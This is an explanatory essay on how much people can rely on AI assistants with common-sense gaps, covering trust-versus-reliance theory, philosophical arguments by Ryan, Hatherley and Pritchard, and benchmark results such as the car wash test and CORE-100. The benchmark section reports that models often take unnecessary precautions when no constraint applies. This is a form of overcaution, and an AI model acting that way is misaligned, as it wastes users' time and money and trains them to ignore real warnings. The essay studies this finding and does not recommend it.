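# How far to rely on AI systems that have gaps in common sense

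## What relying on an AI system means, and why common sense matters to it

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. They can write working software and solve difficult mathematics problems, but they sometimes miss things that almost any adult would notice. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) describes an example from February 2026, when a user of the social network Mastodon told four assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four recommended walking, although he needed to drive to get the car there.

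The question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash is useful because it is so easy. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that answering it takes no specialist knowledge, only noticing that the unstated need to have the car there overrides the conspicuous cue of a short distance. A hidden constraint is an unstated fact that determines which action can achieve the goal. Four newer models all chose driving in *I want to wash my car*, an online poll by the software vendor Opper AI, so this particular example may not stay useful. The practical problem it illustrates is how far a person should rely on a system that can give an expert answer to one question and miss the obvious in the next.

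### Reliance, trust and the terms around them

To rely on a system is to act on the assumption that it will do what one needs it to do. A tenant who has moved abroad and uses an AI assistant to translate her correspondence with her landlord relies on it when she signs a reply in a language she barely reads. Trust is the confidence that often goes with reliance, as it does for this tenant, who signs without unease. Either can occur without the other. A tenant who cannot afford a translator may sign with serious misgivings, and someone else may have every confidence in the assistant but never use it because a neighbour translates faster.

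Scholars disagree about what trust adds to reliance and whether a machine can be trusted at all. Psychologists who study machines mostly use a fairly minimal notion of trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. On this account, beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on it, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. Operators who have little trust in the machine and a lot of confidence in themselves tend to do the work by hand.

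Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that make trusting or relying on it warranted. If the assistant translates rental letters accurately, including kinds of letters that are new to it, it is trustworthy for that job even if the tenant has never heard of it.

A user has calibrated trust when their confidence in a system matches its reliability on the task. Suppose an AI assistant gets 98 of 100 routine letters right but only 70 of 100 letters that contain legal clauses. A tenant with calibrated trust would be nearly sure of a letter about the boiler but much less sure of one about ending the lease.

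Appropriate reliance means judging whether each piece of advice is right or wrong, then following it if it is right and setting it aside if it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, take a definition with the same core from earlier research. The tenant relies appropriately if she accepts the sentence with the inspection date but rejects the one that has turned a three-month notice period into three weeks, because three weeks struck her as absurd. If she signs the letter with the three weeks still in it, she has overrelied. Overreliance also includes delegating tasks the system cannot handle, such as letting the assistant negotiate a new lease. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, such as paying a translator to redo a letter that was already correct, or refusing to use the assistant even for the boiler.

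### Why a high score is not enough

Suppose a user asks a system 200 questions and accepts every answer, and the system is right 95% of the time. She ends up with 190 right answers, which is a good result, but she has also accepted all 10 wrong ones. She would still accept every answer if the system's accuracy fell to 50%. Raees and Papangelis would say that she is merely complying with the system.

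Suppose another user has a worse system, which gets 160 of 200 answers right (80%) and 40 wrong. He accepts 152 of the right answers (95%) and 4 of the wrong ones (10%), a gap of 85 percentage points. He accepts fewer wrong answers than the woman with the better system, but he also rejects 8 right ones and has to deal with 44 questions by other means. Her gap is zero, the same as someone who accepts answers by coin toss would have on average.

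Calibrated trust does not help a user identify the wrong answers either. If she knows that a system is 95% accurate and is therefore 95% confident in each answer, her confidence is well calibrated, but it is the same for every answer, so she cannot use it to tell which ones are wrong.

One objection to this standard is that it asks too much, since nobody catches every error and checking takes time. Lee and See themselves allow that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will then be wrong, and that seems right. If each of the ten errors takes a minute to repair, accepting all 200 answers is sensible; if one of them is a wrong notice period on a lease, it probably isn't. The standard still holds, though, because accepting everything is a good policy only when the errors it lets through do little harm. People who have stopped checking will miss errors like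 the car wash one, even though picturing the trip for a moment is enough to catch them.

### Where the ideas come from

Research on automation in cockpits, ships and factories worked out most of these distinctions long before language models existed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2023) traces the subject to the 1980s, when studies found that people followed the advice of computer decision aids even when it was clearly wrong or irrelevant. In 1987 Muir proposed a model for calibrating users' trust in such aids, and Kraus et al. (2019) draw on her work when they define calibrated trust as trust that exactly matches what the system can do. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, an early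 sign that attitude and behaviour can change independently.

The terms *misuse* and *disuse* come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They define *use* as an operator's voluntary choice to turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead people to stop monitoring properly or to make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglect of automation that would have helped, and they say false alarms commonly cause it. False alarms are a problem partly because the events being detected are rare. A fire detector might catch every fire and give a false alarm on only 1% of days without one. But if fires break out on one day in a thousand, it will give about ten false alarms for every real one, and people will learn to ignore it. Designers who forget how rare fires are will build such a detector and think it excellent. Parasuraman and Riley also describe *abuse*, in which designers and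 managers automate whatever they can, with too little thought for how people will perform alongside the automation, and leave the operator to do the rest.

Seven years later, Lee and See described cases of both too much and too little reliance on automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See recommend trust that matches a system's capability, and they distinguish three ways trust can fail to match it.

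*Calibration*, in their sense, is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust and trust below it is distrust. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes different levels of capability. Suppose the tenant's assistant also reads handwritten notes, but gets only 45 in 100 right. With equal numbers of routine letters (98% right), legal letters (70%) and notes (45%), its average is 71%. A tenant who feels 71% sure of every reading is right on average but has no resolution. She doubts its reading of the boiler letter for no reason and trusts its reading of a handwritten note far too much.

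*Specificity* concerns what a person's trust applies to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts or distrusts particular functions of the machine rather than the whole, as this tenant has done. With high temporal specificity, trust also changes with the moment or situation. A tenant whose assistant received a new underlying model overnight would need some temporal specificity, because last month's experience may no longer apply.

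Using a system does not by itself bring any of this about. Lee and See describe a loop in which people leave a distrusted system switched off and so learn little about it, while they check a highly trusted one less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. However, in laboratory experiments, when one automatic controller developed a fault, participants' trust in other, independent controllers did not fall. People can trust some parts of a machine more than others, at least when it has separate parts that they can see. A chat assistant offers the same text box for tax law and for car washes, so its users have much less to help them judge which kinds of question it handles reliably.

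Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of appropriate trust and note that researchers confuse it with appropriate reliance. Treating trust as the user's confidence in the system and reliance as what the user does avoids most of this confusion.

### What common sense covers

Common sense has no settled definition. In discussions of AI, it usually means the everyday knowledge that people use without stating it. This includes physical knowledge (water runs through holes), social knowledge (a guest who mentions how late it is probably wants to leave), causal knowledge (nothing done today changes yesterday's weather), and practical knowledge of what has to be in place before a plan can work.

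Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote test questions around four ways of violating such knowledge, and their examples give a fair idea of the range:

- The tool lacks a property that the job requires, like a slotted spoon for carrying water.
- The surroundings rule the action out. A lighter will not light 50 metres under water, and a petrol station cannot fuel a battery-electric car.
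- The plan runs against time or the body, as when someone buys umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- An institution will not accept the substitute. A photograph of banknotes is not legal tender.

Ordinary requests for advice have the same structure. Li and colleagues mention a nearby pharmacy that cannot fill the prescription and a cheap copy shop that cannot certify the document. In each case, the attractive option fails to meet a requirement that the person asking did not think to mention.

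A common-sense gap is a kind of everyday inference that most people make unprompted and a given system often fails to make. A system can have such a gap even when it has learned the knowledge it needs. Wu and colleagues found that models which had gone along with an impossible task could often state the relevant fact when asked about it separately. A user may therefore find that an assistant can explain that a car wash needs a car, yet still leaves the car out of its plan.

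This kind of knowledge has long been hard for machines to acquire and use, because people seldom write down what everybody knows, the list of such facts is endless, and nearly every rule has exceptions. The best-known statement of the difficulty is the frame problem, which McCarthy and Hayes described in 1969. A program might reason from a list of facts and a list of what each action changes, including the rule that a person who walks to the car wash is then at the car wash. That rule does not imply that the car is still in the driveway or that the house is still white, so the programmer has to add such statements. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there may be close to 100,000 of them. Logicians later found more compact ways to write this down, but the broader problem remained of how a system can pick out, from everything it might consider, the few unstated facts that matter now. Jo reads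 the car wash question as a modern case, because a human reader knows at once where the car is, although the question leaves this out. A language model does not work from a hand-written list of rules, so it avoids the old form of the problem, but it can plainly still have trouble picking out the relevant facts.

### Judging competence by human standards

People judge one another's competence mostly without testing it, and they rely on common sense to do so. A client who cannot check a lawyer's reading of a statute can still assume that anyone able to read statutes knows a letter has to be posted before it arrives. Lee and See give the example of engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of what they know about the individual. Examiners test the hard material because they make the same assumption, that anyone who has come that far knows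 the easy material.

People learn about car washes well before they learn contract law, but that order is a poor guide to which questions a language model will get right. Strong performance on hard questions is therefore weak evidence about easy ones. The way models write makes this easy to forget. Lee and See, who had much cruder machines in mind, warned that a computer's "etiquette" can lead people to put it in the wrong category and form distorted expectations of what it can do. A model's fluent, courteous paragraph reads like the work of an educated adult, so readers will tend to expect the model to have the rest of an educated adult's abilities.

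The inference can also mislead in the other direction. Someone who sees an assistant recommend walking to the car wash may decide that it is stupid and stop using it to find errors in spreadsheets, which it may do very well. If a person made a blunder that big, it would be a reason to doubt nearly everything else they said.

Human competence is also uneven, and some brilliant specialists are unreliable at simple errands. AI systems may differ from people in this respect only by degree. But people know from a lifetime's experience how others fail when they are tired, hurried or outside their field, and they make allowances almost without thinking. They have no such experience with a given model, and the next version may fail in different places. Until they have it, it is safer to judge the model on the task they want done.

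## Whether AI systems can be trusted or only relied on

In everyday English, *trust* and *rely on* are nearly interchangeable. *Keep Trusting*, a paper on whether AI can be trustworthy, notes that people can sensibly say they trust a scale or rely on a cardiologist, which makes intuitions about trusting AI hard to test. Philosophers separate the two words, and most accept what Katherine Hawley described in 2014 as the standard view, that trust involves reliance plus some extra factor. If only people can supply that factor, users can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Philosophers who deny that anyone can trust AI still disagree about whether users should act on its answers without checking them.

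### What trust adds to reliance

Goodwill may be what distinguishes trust from reliance. Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, imagines a local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, relying on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers, because they now count on those shoppers' fear rather than their goodwill. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their goodwill, and so accepting that they could do harm but not expecting them to.

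Trust differs from mere reliance in that it can be betrayed. Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. A friend who repeats a secret does betray the person who confided it.

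Goodwill explains trust in friends better than trust in professionals. A tax adviser may feel nothing for a client and still deserve her trust. On Hawley's own account, the client trusts the adviser if she believes he has committed himself to preparing her return properly and relies on him to do it. Russell Hardin proposed a third candidate, *encapsulated interest*, on which one person trusts another when she believes he takes her interests into account because they are hers. A builder who hopes for years of work from the same client has a reason to take her interests into account in this way.

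None of these definitions of trust covers every case. In Richard Holton's example, a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill but does not trust the victim. A small child trusts a parent without weighing anyone's interests. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, concludes from such counterexamples that no single definition of trust between people is a safe starting point for discussing trust in machines.

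### The argument that trusting AI is a category mistake

A category mistake applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing, like asking what Tuesday weighs. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, and Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argue that trusting an AI system is a mistake of this sort. Both object to a European Commission expert group's call for "trustworthy AI". The reasoning they share has three premises and a conclusion:

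1. Trust takes more than confidence that someone will do a thing, belief in their competence, and vulnerability if they fail. The truster must also suppose that they have the right motive or an obligation to do it, which is why they can betray her.
2. Only a being that can care about the truster, or that others can hold responsible, has such a motive or obligation.
3. AI systems cannot care about anyone, and nobody can hold them responsible.
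4. So nobody can trust an AI system, and what people call trust in AI is really reliance.

Hatherley supports the first premise with the example of a burglar who has noticed that a homeowner is out from nine to seven every Monday. The burglar relies on her to go out next Monday too, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on his behaviour, but since they never trusted him, he could disappoint them without betraying them. Some accounts of trust, which Ryan calls *rational*, require only a well-founded prediction of what someone will do. He grants that AI can satisfy these accounts, but he thinks they describe reliance rather than trust.

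In support of the other two premises, Ryan argues that a program can imitate an emotional reaction without feeling anything, so its decisions do not matter to it. Hatherley adds that if a diagnostic system's error led to an avoidable death, people would blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital, and it would make no sense to blame the system. Some philosophers credit AI with a minimal kind of agency, which Starke and colleagues compare to that of the Berlin key. This key cannot be removed from the lock until the door is locked, so it helps to make people lock up. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, doubt that such minimal agency can support the expectations that go with trust, and they seem right, since a Berlin key does not wrong anyone when it jams.

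The first premise is more open to doubt. It takes a definition that philosophers developed for relations between people and applies it to machines, and Ferrario points out that this choice needs its own defence. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) argues that accounts of trust restricted to agents limit people's ability to *distrust* things that are not agents. Hawley treats distrust as a moral criticism, not just a lack of trust. If a chatbot cannot break a commitment, on her view nobody can distrust it, and the sensible advice "don't trust what it says about your lease" involves the same mistake as trusting it.

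Even if the argument succeeds, it gives users no reason to think that the answers are wrong. Hatherley expects that if AI systems come to outperform doctors at diagnosis, doctors will be obliged to defer to them, and he worries about how this would affect the relationship between doctor and patient. Ryan's main practical worry is that calling a machine trustworthy makes it easier for its makers to escape blame. He has no objection to trusting the people or the company behind a system. In his example, an eBay buyer relies on the website and its algorithms but can trust the firm to deal with fraud. Someone who takes advice from a chatbot should therefore know who, if anyone, will answer for a mistake, because a courteous reply does not mean that anybody has accepted responsibility for it.

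### Accounts that leave room for trust in AI

Other philosophers still use the word *trust* for AI, but in a narrower sense. In *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?*, Alvarado (2022) argues that AI deserves at most *epistemic trust*, which people give to someone or something strictly for its capacity to provide information. He reasons that people design and use AI mainly to extend what they can know. On this view, it can make sense to trust an assistant to summarise a report, but not to be on one's side in a quarrel.

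Epistemic trust needs grounds, and the obvious place to look for them is inside the system. But neural networks are too complex for anyone to follow step by step, and a second program that explains the first may itself be wrong. *Computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek proposed in 2018 for computer simulations, looks for grounds elsewhere. It holds that people can justifiably believe a system's outputs if a reliable process produces them, even if nobody can see how it works. Durán and Pozzi list three kinds of evidence that the process is reliable:

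- its technical performance, including how developers collected the data and tested the system
- how well it embodies established scientific knowledge and practice
- whether its results survive debate and testing by other researchers

They illustrate the last with BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system whose output pointed to the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. The dispute gave everyone a better idea of when to believe the output, without anyone having to examine the system's inner workings.

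Computational reliabilism has difficulty with rare, grave failures. Durán and Pozzi imagine a cancer-diagnosis system that usually agrees with specialists but tells one patient with cancer that they are healthy. The system still counts as reliable, and it is unclear whether doctors may keep relying on it as before. The definition is also lenient, since it requires scientifically valid outputs only "more often than not", which 51 right answers in 100 would satisfy. And if people have only a few of the relevant indicators, they can give those few too much weight. This problem is worse for users of general assistants, because nobody reviews the advice a chatbot gives a tenant about a lease, whereas a drug candidate goes through trials and public argument before anyone takes it.

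On a third approach, the less someone monitors a system she relies on, the more she trusts it. In work on digital communication from 2010, Mariarosaria Taddeo treated trust as a property that a relation such as reliance can have and that saves the truster effort. Loi and colleagues later added the expected gain from relying to this account, a gain that rises with the user's confidence in the system. Ferrario takes up both ideas and notes that Baier, too, thought trust involves "economizing on monitoring".

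His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to read X-rays for signs of COVID-19. Bob accepts the system's correct readings and rejects its wrong ones, but to do this he consults the documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. If he takes 20 minutes to check each scan and a colleague with equally good results takes two, Bob spends 30 more hours over 100 scans. Both rely on the system appropriately, but the colleague trusts it more and relies on it more efficiently.

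Durán and Pozzi ask of a closely related account by Ferrario and colleagues why reliance should become trust just because someone stops monitoring. People rely on plenty of things they never check. But in practice, how much someone checks matters more than whether we call it reliance or trust. A more serious problem is that a careless user would count as highly trusting and very efficient. Ferrario guards against this by requiring that reliance also be *calibrated*, meaning based on an accurate view of what the system can do. Bob's hours of checking could then be worthwhile if they justify checking less later.

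### Pritchard's argument that generative AI is unsafe

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accepts that generative AI is right most of the time but argues that people should not trust it as a source of information. He distinguishes *interpersonal trust*, which people have in one another, from *object trust*, which they have in parachutes, cars and weather apps. He considers both kinds of trust because generative AI is technology but answers as a person would.

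Pritchard proposes a minimal condition for interpersonal trust, that an informant must present what she believes to be true. Liars fail it, even when they accidentally tell the truth. The creationist teacher in Jennifer Lackey's thought experiment also fails it, because she teaches evolution accurately and well as part of her job but believes none of it. Pritchard thinks that a pupil who gave up a religious upbringing because of her lessons would feel betrayed on finding out. Generative AI, in his view, does not understand the language it produces and so cannot believe any of it, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. People who trust it as they would a person have fallen for the *ELIZA effect*, the tendency to read thought into humanlike output, named after an early chatbot.

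Pritchard acknowledges some disagreement about whether these systems understand anything. But reliance doesn't depend on whether they do, because he also says that the teacher's pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. An informant can be a good source without believing what they say. For users, the most important part of his argument is therefore the part about object trust.

That part depends on *safety*, a term from epistemology, the theory of knowledge, that is unrelated to AI safety. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. If a man survives dangling from a penthouse balcony, his survival is unsafe because he could easily have lost his grip. His survival would be safe if he were watching television in the lounge. Likewise, a person's belief is safe if they could not easily have formed a false one in the same way.

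Safety differs from statistical reliability, which is only a high rate of success. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it *nearly* fail whenever someone pulls the cord. It is reliable but unsafe, and he thinks nobody should trust it. He says this is why parachutes have a second canopy, which opens if the first fails, so the parachutist could not easily end up without an open canopy.

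Pritchard makes the same point about knowledge with a lottery. Someone who concludes from the long odds alone that her ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she does not know it, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because the paper takes great care to print it correctly. Pritchard asks how people would feel if an acquaintance tore up their ticket because of the odds alone. Most would be appalled, and would say that the acquaintance didn't know it was a losing ticket.

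Pritchard then argues that generative AI resembles the flawed parachute. His main evidence is *hallucination*, in which a system presents invented information as fact, sometimes with invented sources. He thinks a hallucinating system is neither trying to be accurate, as a mistaken expert is, nor trying to mislead, as a liar is, because it will usually retract the claim as soon as the user objects. He calls this "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from Johan Fredrikzon. The system gives accurate answers by default because training makes it imitate expert responses, but nothing in it is concerned with truth, so it also gives false answers easily and in surprising places. He also cites 2019 research on image recognition, in which a change too small for people to see could turn a correct description into a wildly wrong one.

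He concludes that generative AI is reliable but unsafe, so it is inappropriate to rely on it for information, and people cannot gain knowledge by trusting it. On his view, they can still gain knowledge with its help, as long as they have independent support for what it tells them.

### How far the argument holds

The parachute example is less convincing than it looks, because the odds alone are reason enough to want a second canopy, without appealing to safety in Pritchard's sense. A 99% success rate is terrible for a parachute, since someone who made 200 jumps would have about a 13% chance of surviving them all. With two canopies that fail independently, each 1% of the time, both fail on one jump in 10,000, and the chance of surviving 200 jumps rises to 98%.

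The lottery example separates safety from probability better. Suppose one ticket in 10 million wins and a newspaper misprints one result in 100,000. Concluding from the odds that a ticket lost is then 100 times less likely to lead to a false belief than reading the result in the paper, but it still seems that only the reader knows the ticket lost. However, the ticket-holder can reasonably *act* as though she has lost, by going to work the next day and not spending the prize money. Tearing up the ticket would be foolish because it throws away a small chance of a fortune and gains nothing. The example therefore supports a link between knowledge and safety, but does not show that acting on an unsafe belief is always wrong. Pritchard's claim that reliance is appropriate only when the outcome is safe seems too strong, since a car that barely starts each morning is good enough for an errand that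 can wait.

It is also unclear what counts as "easily". Suppose one factory makes 100 parachutes that all nearly fail on every jump, and another makes 99 sound ones and one that cannot open. Both could have the same 99% success rate, but the second factory's 99 sound parachutes could not easily fail. Hallucinations show that AI systems sometimes go badly wrong, but not that every correct answer could easily have been wrong. An assistant will probably name Paris as the capital of France however the user words the question, while its page reference for an obscure court ruling might change each time the user asks.

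Pritchard could reply that the user doesn't know which parachute she has picked up. If she takes whichever comes to hand, she could easily have taken the bad one, so her method is unsafe even if her parachute is sound. This seems right and is probably the best way to read his argument. It is a strong objection to believing whatever an assistant says, but a much weaker one to relying on the assistant for a narrow kind of question where its answers stay right when the wording and details change. The argument cannot settle by itself how narrow that kind has to be, because epistemologists have no agreed rule for how broadly to describe the method behind a belief. But a small edit to an everyday question can expose an error, so the kind may need to be narrower than users expect.

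Indifference to truth does not by itself make a source unsafe, in the sense that it could easily be wrong. A thermometer is indifferent to truth, yet a well-made one is safe. The creationist teacher is safe too, because she knows the syllabus and sticks to it. A good deal of honest human testimony is unsafe, such as directions from a sincere stranger in a town he half remembers. A system's readiness to back down is also weak evidence that it is unsafe, because a system that gives way whenever a user objects would take back true answers just as quickly as false ones.

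People have the advantage that they can be held responsible for what they tell others, even if not every informant is safe. Scientists constantly depend on work they cannot check themselves, and Koskinen (2023) describes how they manage this through institutions and relationships of trust between accountable people. She argues that relying on opaque AI systems is "blind" by comparison. The newspaper in the lottery example is similarly safe because its staff check the numbers and have to answer for mistakes. This suggests that the organisation around an AI system could make its output safer without changing the system itself.

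Pritchard allows that checking can make up for an unsafe source, but this works only if the check would have caught an error. Suppose an assistant tells a tenant that her notice period is three months, and she then finds the clause in her lease. If the assistant had said three weeks, she would have discovered the mistake when she read the lease, so her belief is now safe. That safety comes mostly from the lease, though the assistant may have saved her an hour by telling her where to look. Asking the same assistant whether it is sure would add much less, since whatever caused an error the first time could easily cause it again.

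Common-sense errors are harder to catch this way, because every statement in the answer may be true. In the car wash case, the distance is right and walking is good exercise. The user can catch the omission only by asking whether the plan would achieve what she wants.

### What the dispute changes for a user

Ryan and Hatherley deny that anyone can trust AI, but on their argument users may still act on unchecked output when the system is reliable enough for the purpose. On Alvarado's view, users may do so if they have grounds for confidence in the system as a source of that kind of information. Under computational reliabilism, they may do so when there is good evidence that the process works for the task, though the problem of rare failures remains. On Ferrario's view, users may check less and less as they learn what the system does well. Of these philosophers, only Pritchard rules out unchecked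 reliance on generative AI as a source of information, however good its record.

In practice, Pritchard and the reliabilists disagree about fewer cases than this suggests. If a tenant asks an assistant to suggest names for her cat, she is not using it as a source of information, and even Pritchard has no reason to object. If she asks for the date by which she must give notice, the possible loss is large and she can easily check the lease, so a reliabilist who takes rare failures seriously would also tell her to check. They disagree about cases like the fiftieth letter it drafts for her about the boiler, after 49 that caused no trouble. Pritchard would say that she doesn't know the letter is right unless she has checked it, and he may be correct. She can still reasonably send it unchecked if a mistake would only mean sending another email, provided that the first 49 were similar enough to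 be evidence about this one.

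## Where current models lack common sense

Forty-nine good letters from a model are evidence that the fiftieth will be good only if it resembles them in the ways that affect the model's performance, which may differ from the ways that would affect a person's. To find out what affects models, researchers write everyday questions with hidden constraints and see which ones models get wrong. On one test the best models now score about as well as people, but on another the best model fails nearly half the time. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose and scored the questions.

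### What one question can show

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that the vendor Opper put the car wash question to 53 models in February 2026. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 correctly chose driving and 42 chose walking. Opper then asked every model ten more times. Five chose driving every time, 15 did so on some runs, and 33 never did. Six of the 11 that were right at first failed at least once in the repeat runs, including GPT-5, which was right 7 times out of 10.

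Some models gave strange reasons for their answers. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose driving on the first run, arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving 50 metres. On the ten later runs, it gave the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

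Opper also had a data company, Rapidata, put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% chose driving. That is better than 46 of the 53 models (Wunderlich writes 48, but his own counts give 46). Nearly three in ten people still got it wrong. Some of them probably pressed a button without thinking, and few would set off on foot to wash a car. But people do make this mistake, at least when nothing depends on the answer.

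A single question can show that a gap exists and that a model's answer may change from run to run, but not how many other everyday questions models would get wrong in the same way. Even the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that chose driving 80% of the time would still get ten out of ten about one time in nine (0.8 to the power of 10 is 0.11). The question has also become famous, so newer models may have learned the answer from text about it. A model can also choose driving for reasons unrelated to where the car is, as Sonar did in its first run.

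### Why a right answer is ambiguous

Li and colleagues built their study around this last problem. Suppose one model recommends driving because the car has to be at the car wash, and another recommends driving whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. Both get the car wash question right, and asking more questions like it won't distinguish them. Asking about a user who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash will, because the first model recommends walking and the second still recommends driving.

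To apply this idea more widely, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios that each come in two versions. A hidden constraint applies in one version, and a small edit removes it in the other. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can simply carry. In July 2026 they gave both versions to ten models, seven times each, as a choice between two actions. They then calculated each model's selectivity:

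S = pA − pR

Selectivity is pA − pR, where pA is how often the model picks the cautious action when the constraint that requires it is present, and pR is how often it picks that action after the edit removes the constraint. GPT-5.4 has a pA of 0.92 and a pR of 0.31, so its selectivity is 0.61. A model that always picked the cautious action would score 0 (1 − 1), as would one that never picked it (0 − 0). A model scores 1 only if it changes its choice in the right direction in every pair.

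An ordinary test would include only the versions with the constraint. GPT-5.4 misses the constraint in 8.4% of these, so it would score 91.6%. In the versions without the constraint, it wrongly applies one in 30.6% of cases and is right only 69.4% of the time. Its average over both versions is 80.5%, which is 11.1 percentage points below the ordinary test score.

The table gives the results for four of the ten models and for the people who rated the scenarios. Li and colleagues calculated selectivity before rounding, so some values differ slightly from what you get by subtracting the rounded figures.

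| | Constraint present (pA) | Constraint removed (pR) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models acted on constraints that didn't exist more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real one, which would put it first on an ordinary test. But it ranks fourth for selectivity because it took the unnecessary precaution in 18% of the cases without a constraint. This error does less damage than the car wash error, since someone who drives to buy a gift card still gets the gift card. But it wastes time and money, and Parasuraman and Riley's point about false alarms also applies. A user who keeps getting needless precautions may start to ignore the necessary ones.

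The human score of 0.87 is probably too high for people in general. It comes from 22 trained annotators, whose ratings Li and colleagues also used to select the scenarios. They kept a scenario only if at least four of five annotators agreed on the right action in each version. For those scenarios, the annotators could not have a pA below 0.8 or a pR above 0.2, which guarantees a selectivity of at least 0.6. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the score is optimistic and that a fair comparison would need new annotators. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead of 0.01 over these annotators therefore means little, as do any small deficits among the other models.

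### Which constraints models miss

Li and colleagues sort hidden constraints into five families. They tested models on these with CORE-100 and with HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark), an earlier, looser set of 500 prompts that they gave to 14 models. In HOB, the models answered in their own words, and another model graded the answers. The table shows HOB accuracy on the 142 basic prompts where a constraint applied, followed by the average pA and pR in CORE-100.

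| Family | Example | HOB accuracy | CORE-100 pA | CORE-100 pR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Procedural | The shop has already closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |

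Presence constraints are by far the hardest in both sets. The order of the other four is less certain, because procedural constraints come fourth in HOB and first in CORE-100. Models take unnecessary precautions about equally often in every family, so their weakness with presence constraints is specifically a tendency to miss them. In a CORE-100 scenario about whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time.

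Models differ a great deal on presence scenarios. On those in CORE-100, GPT-5.4 made the right choice 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. But on HOB's presence prompts, Opus 4.6 was right only 81% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%. The two sets use different prompts, so they don't measure quite the same thing, but a perfect score on the CORE-100 scenarios clearly didn't mean that a model would always be right on others.

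To see how the error arises, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. They did the same with a coffee shop, which a person can sensibly walk to if it is near. A model that treated the car as a requirement would favour driving to the car wash equally strongly at every distance. Instead, all seven favoured walking less as the distance grew, in much the same way for both errands, and the need for the car only shifted the balance towards driving.

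One of these models, Qwen3-32B, favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away by odds of about 4,400 to 1. For a car wash at the same distance, it still favoured walking by about 130 to 1. As the distance increased, it first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. In effect, it weighed the need for the car against the short distance, even though the trip is pointless without the car.

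GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven to favour driving to the car wash at 100 metres, and its answers followed the same pattern. It had only a slight preference for walking (about 2.5 to 1 for coffee 10 metres away), so a modest shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. In Opper's test, it chose driving on only one run in ten. The two tests used different distances and formats, which was apparently enough to change its usual answer.

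These measurements cover seven openly available models and three errands, so they don't show whether larger commercial models weigh constraints in the same way. HOB gives some reason to think they do. In 19 of its scenarios, the misleading cue comes in three strengths, such as a car wash that is 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy across the 14 models was 70% with the strongest cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weakest. The constraint was the same each time, so a model that properly took it into account would have no reason to do worse when the car wash was closer.

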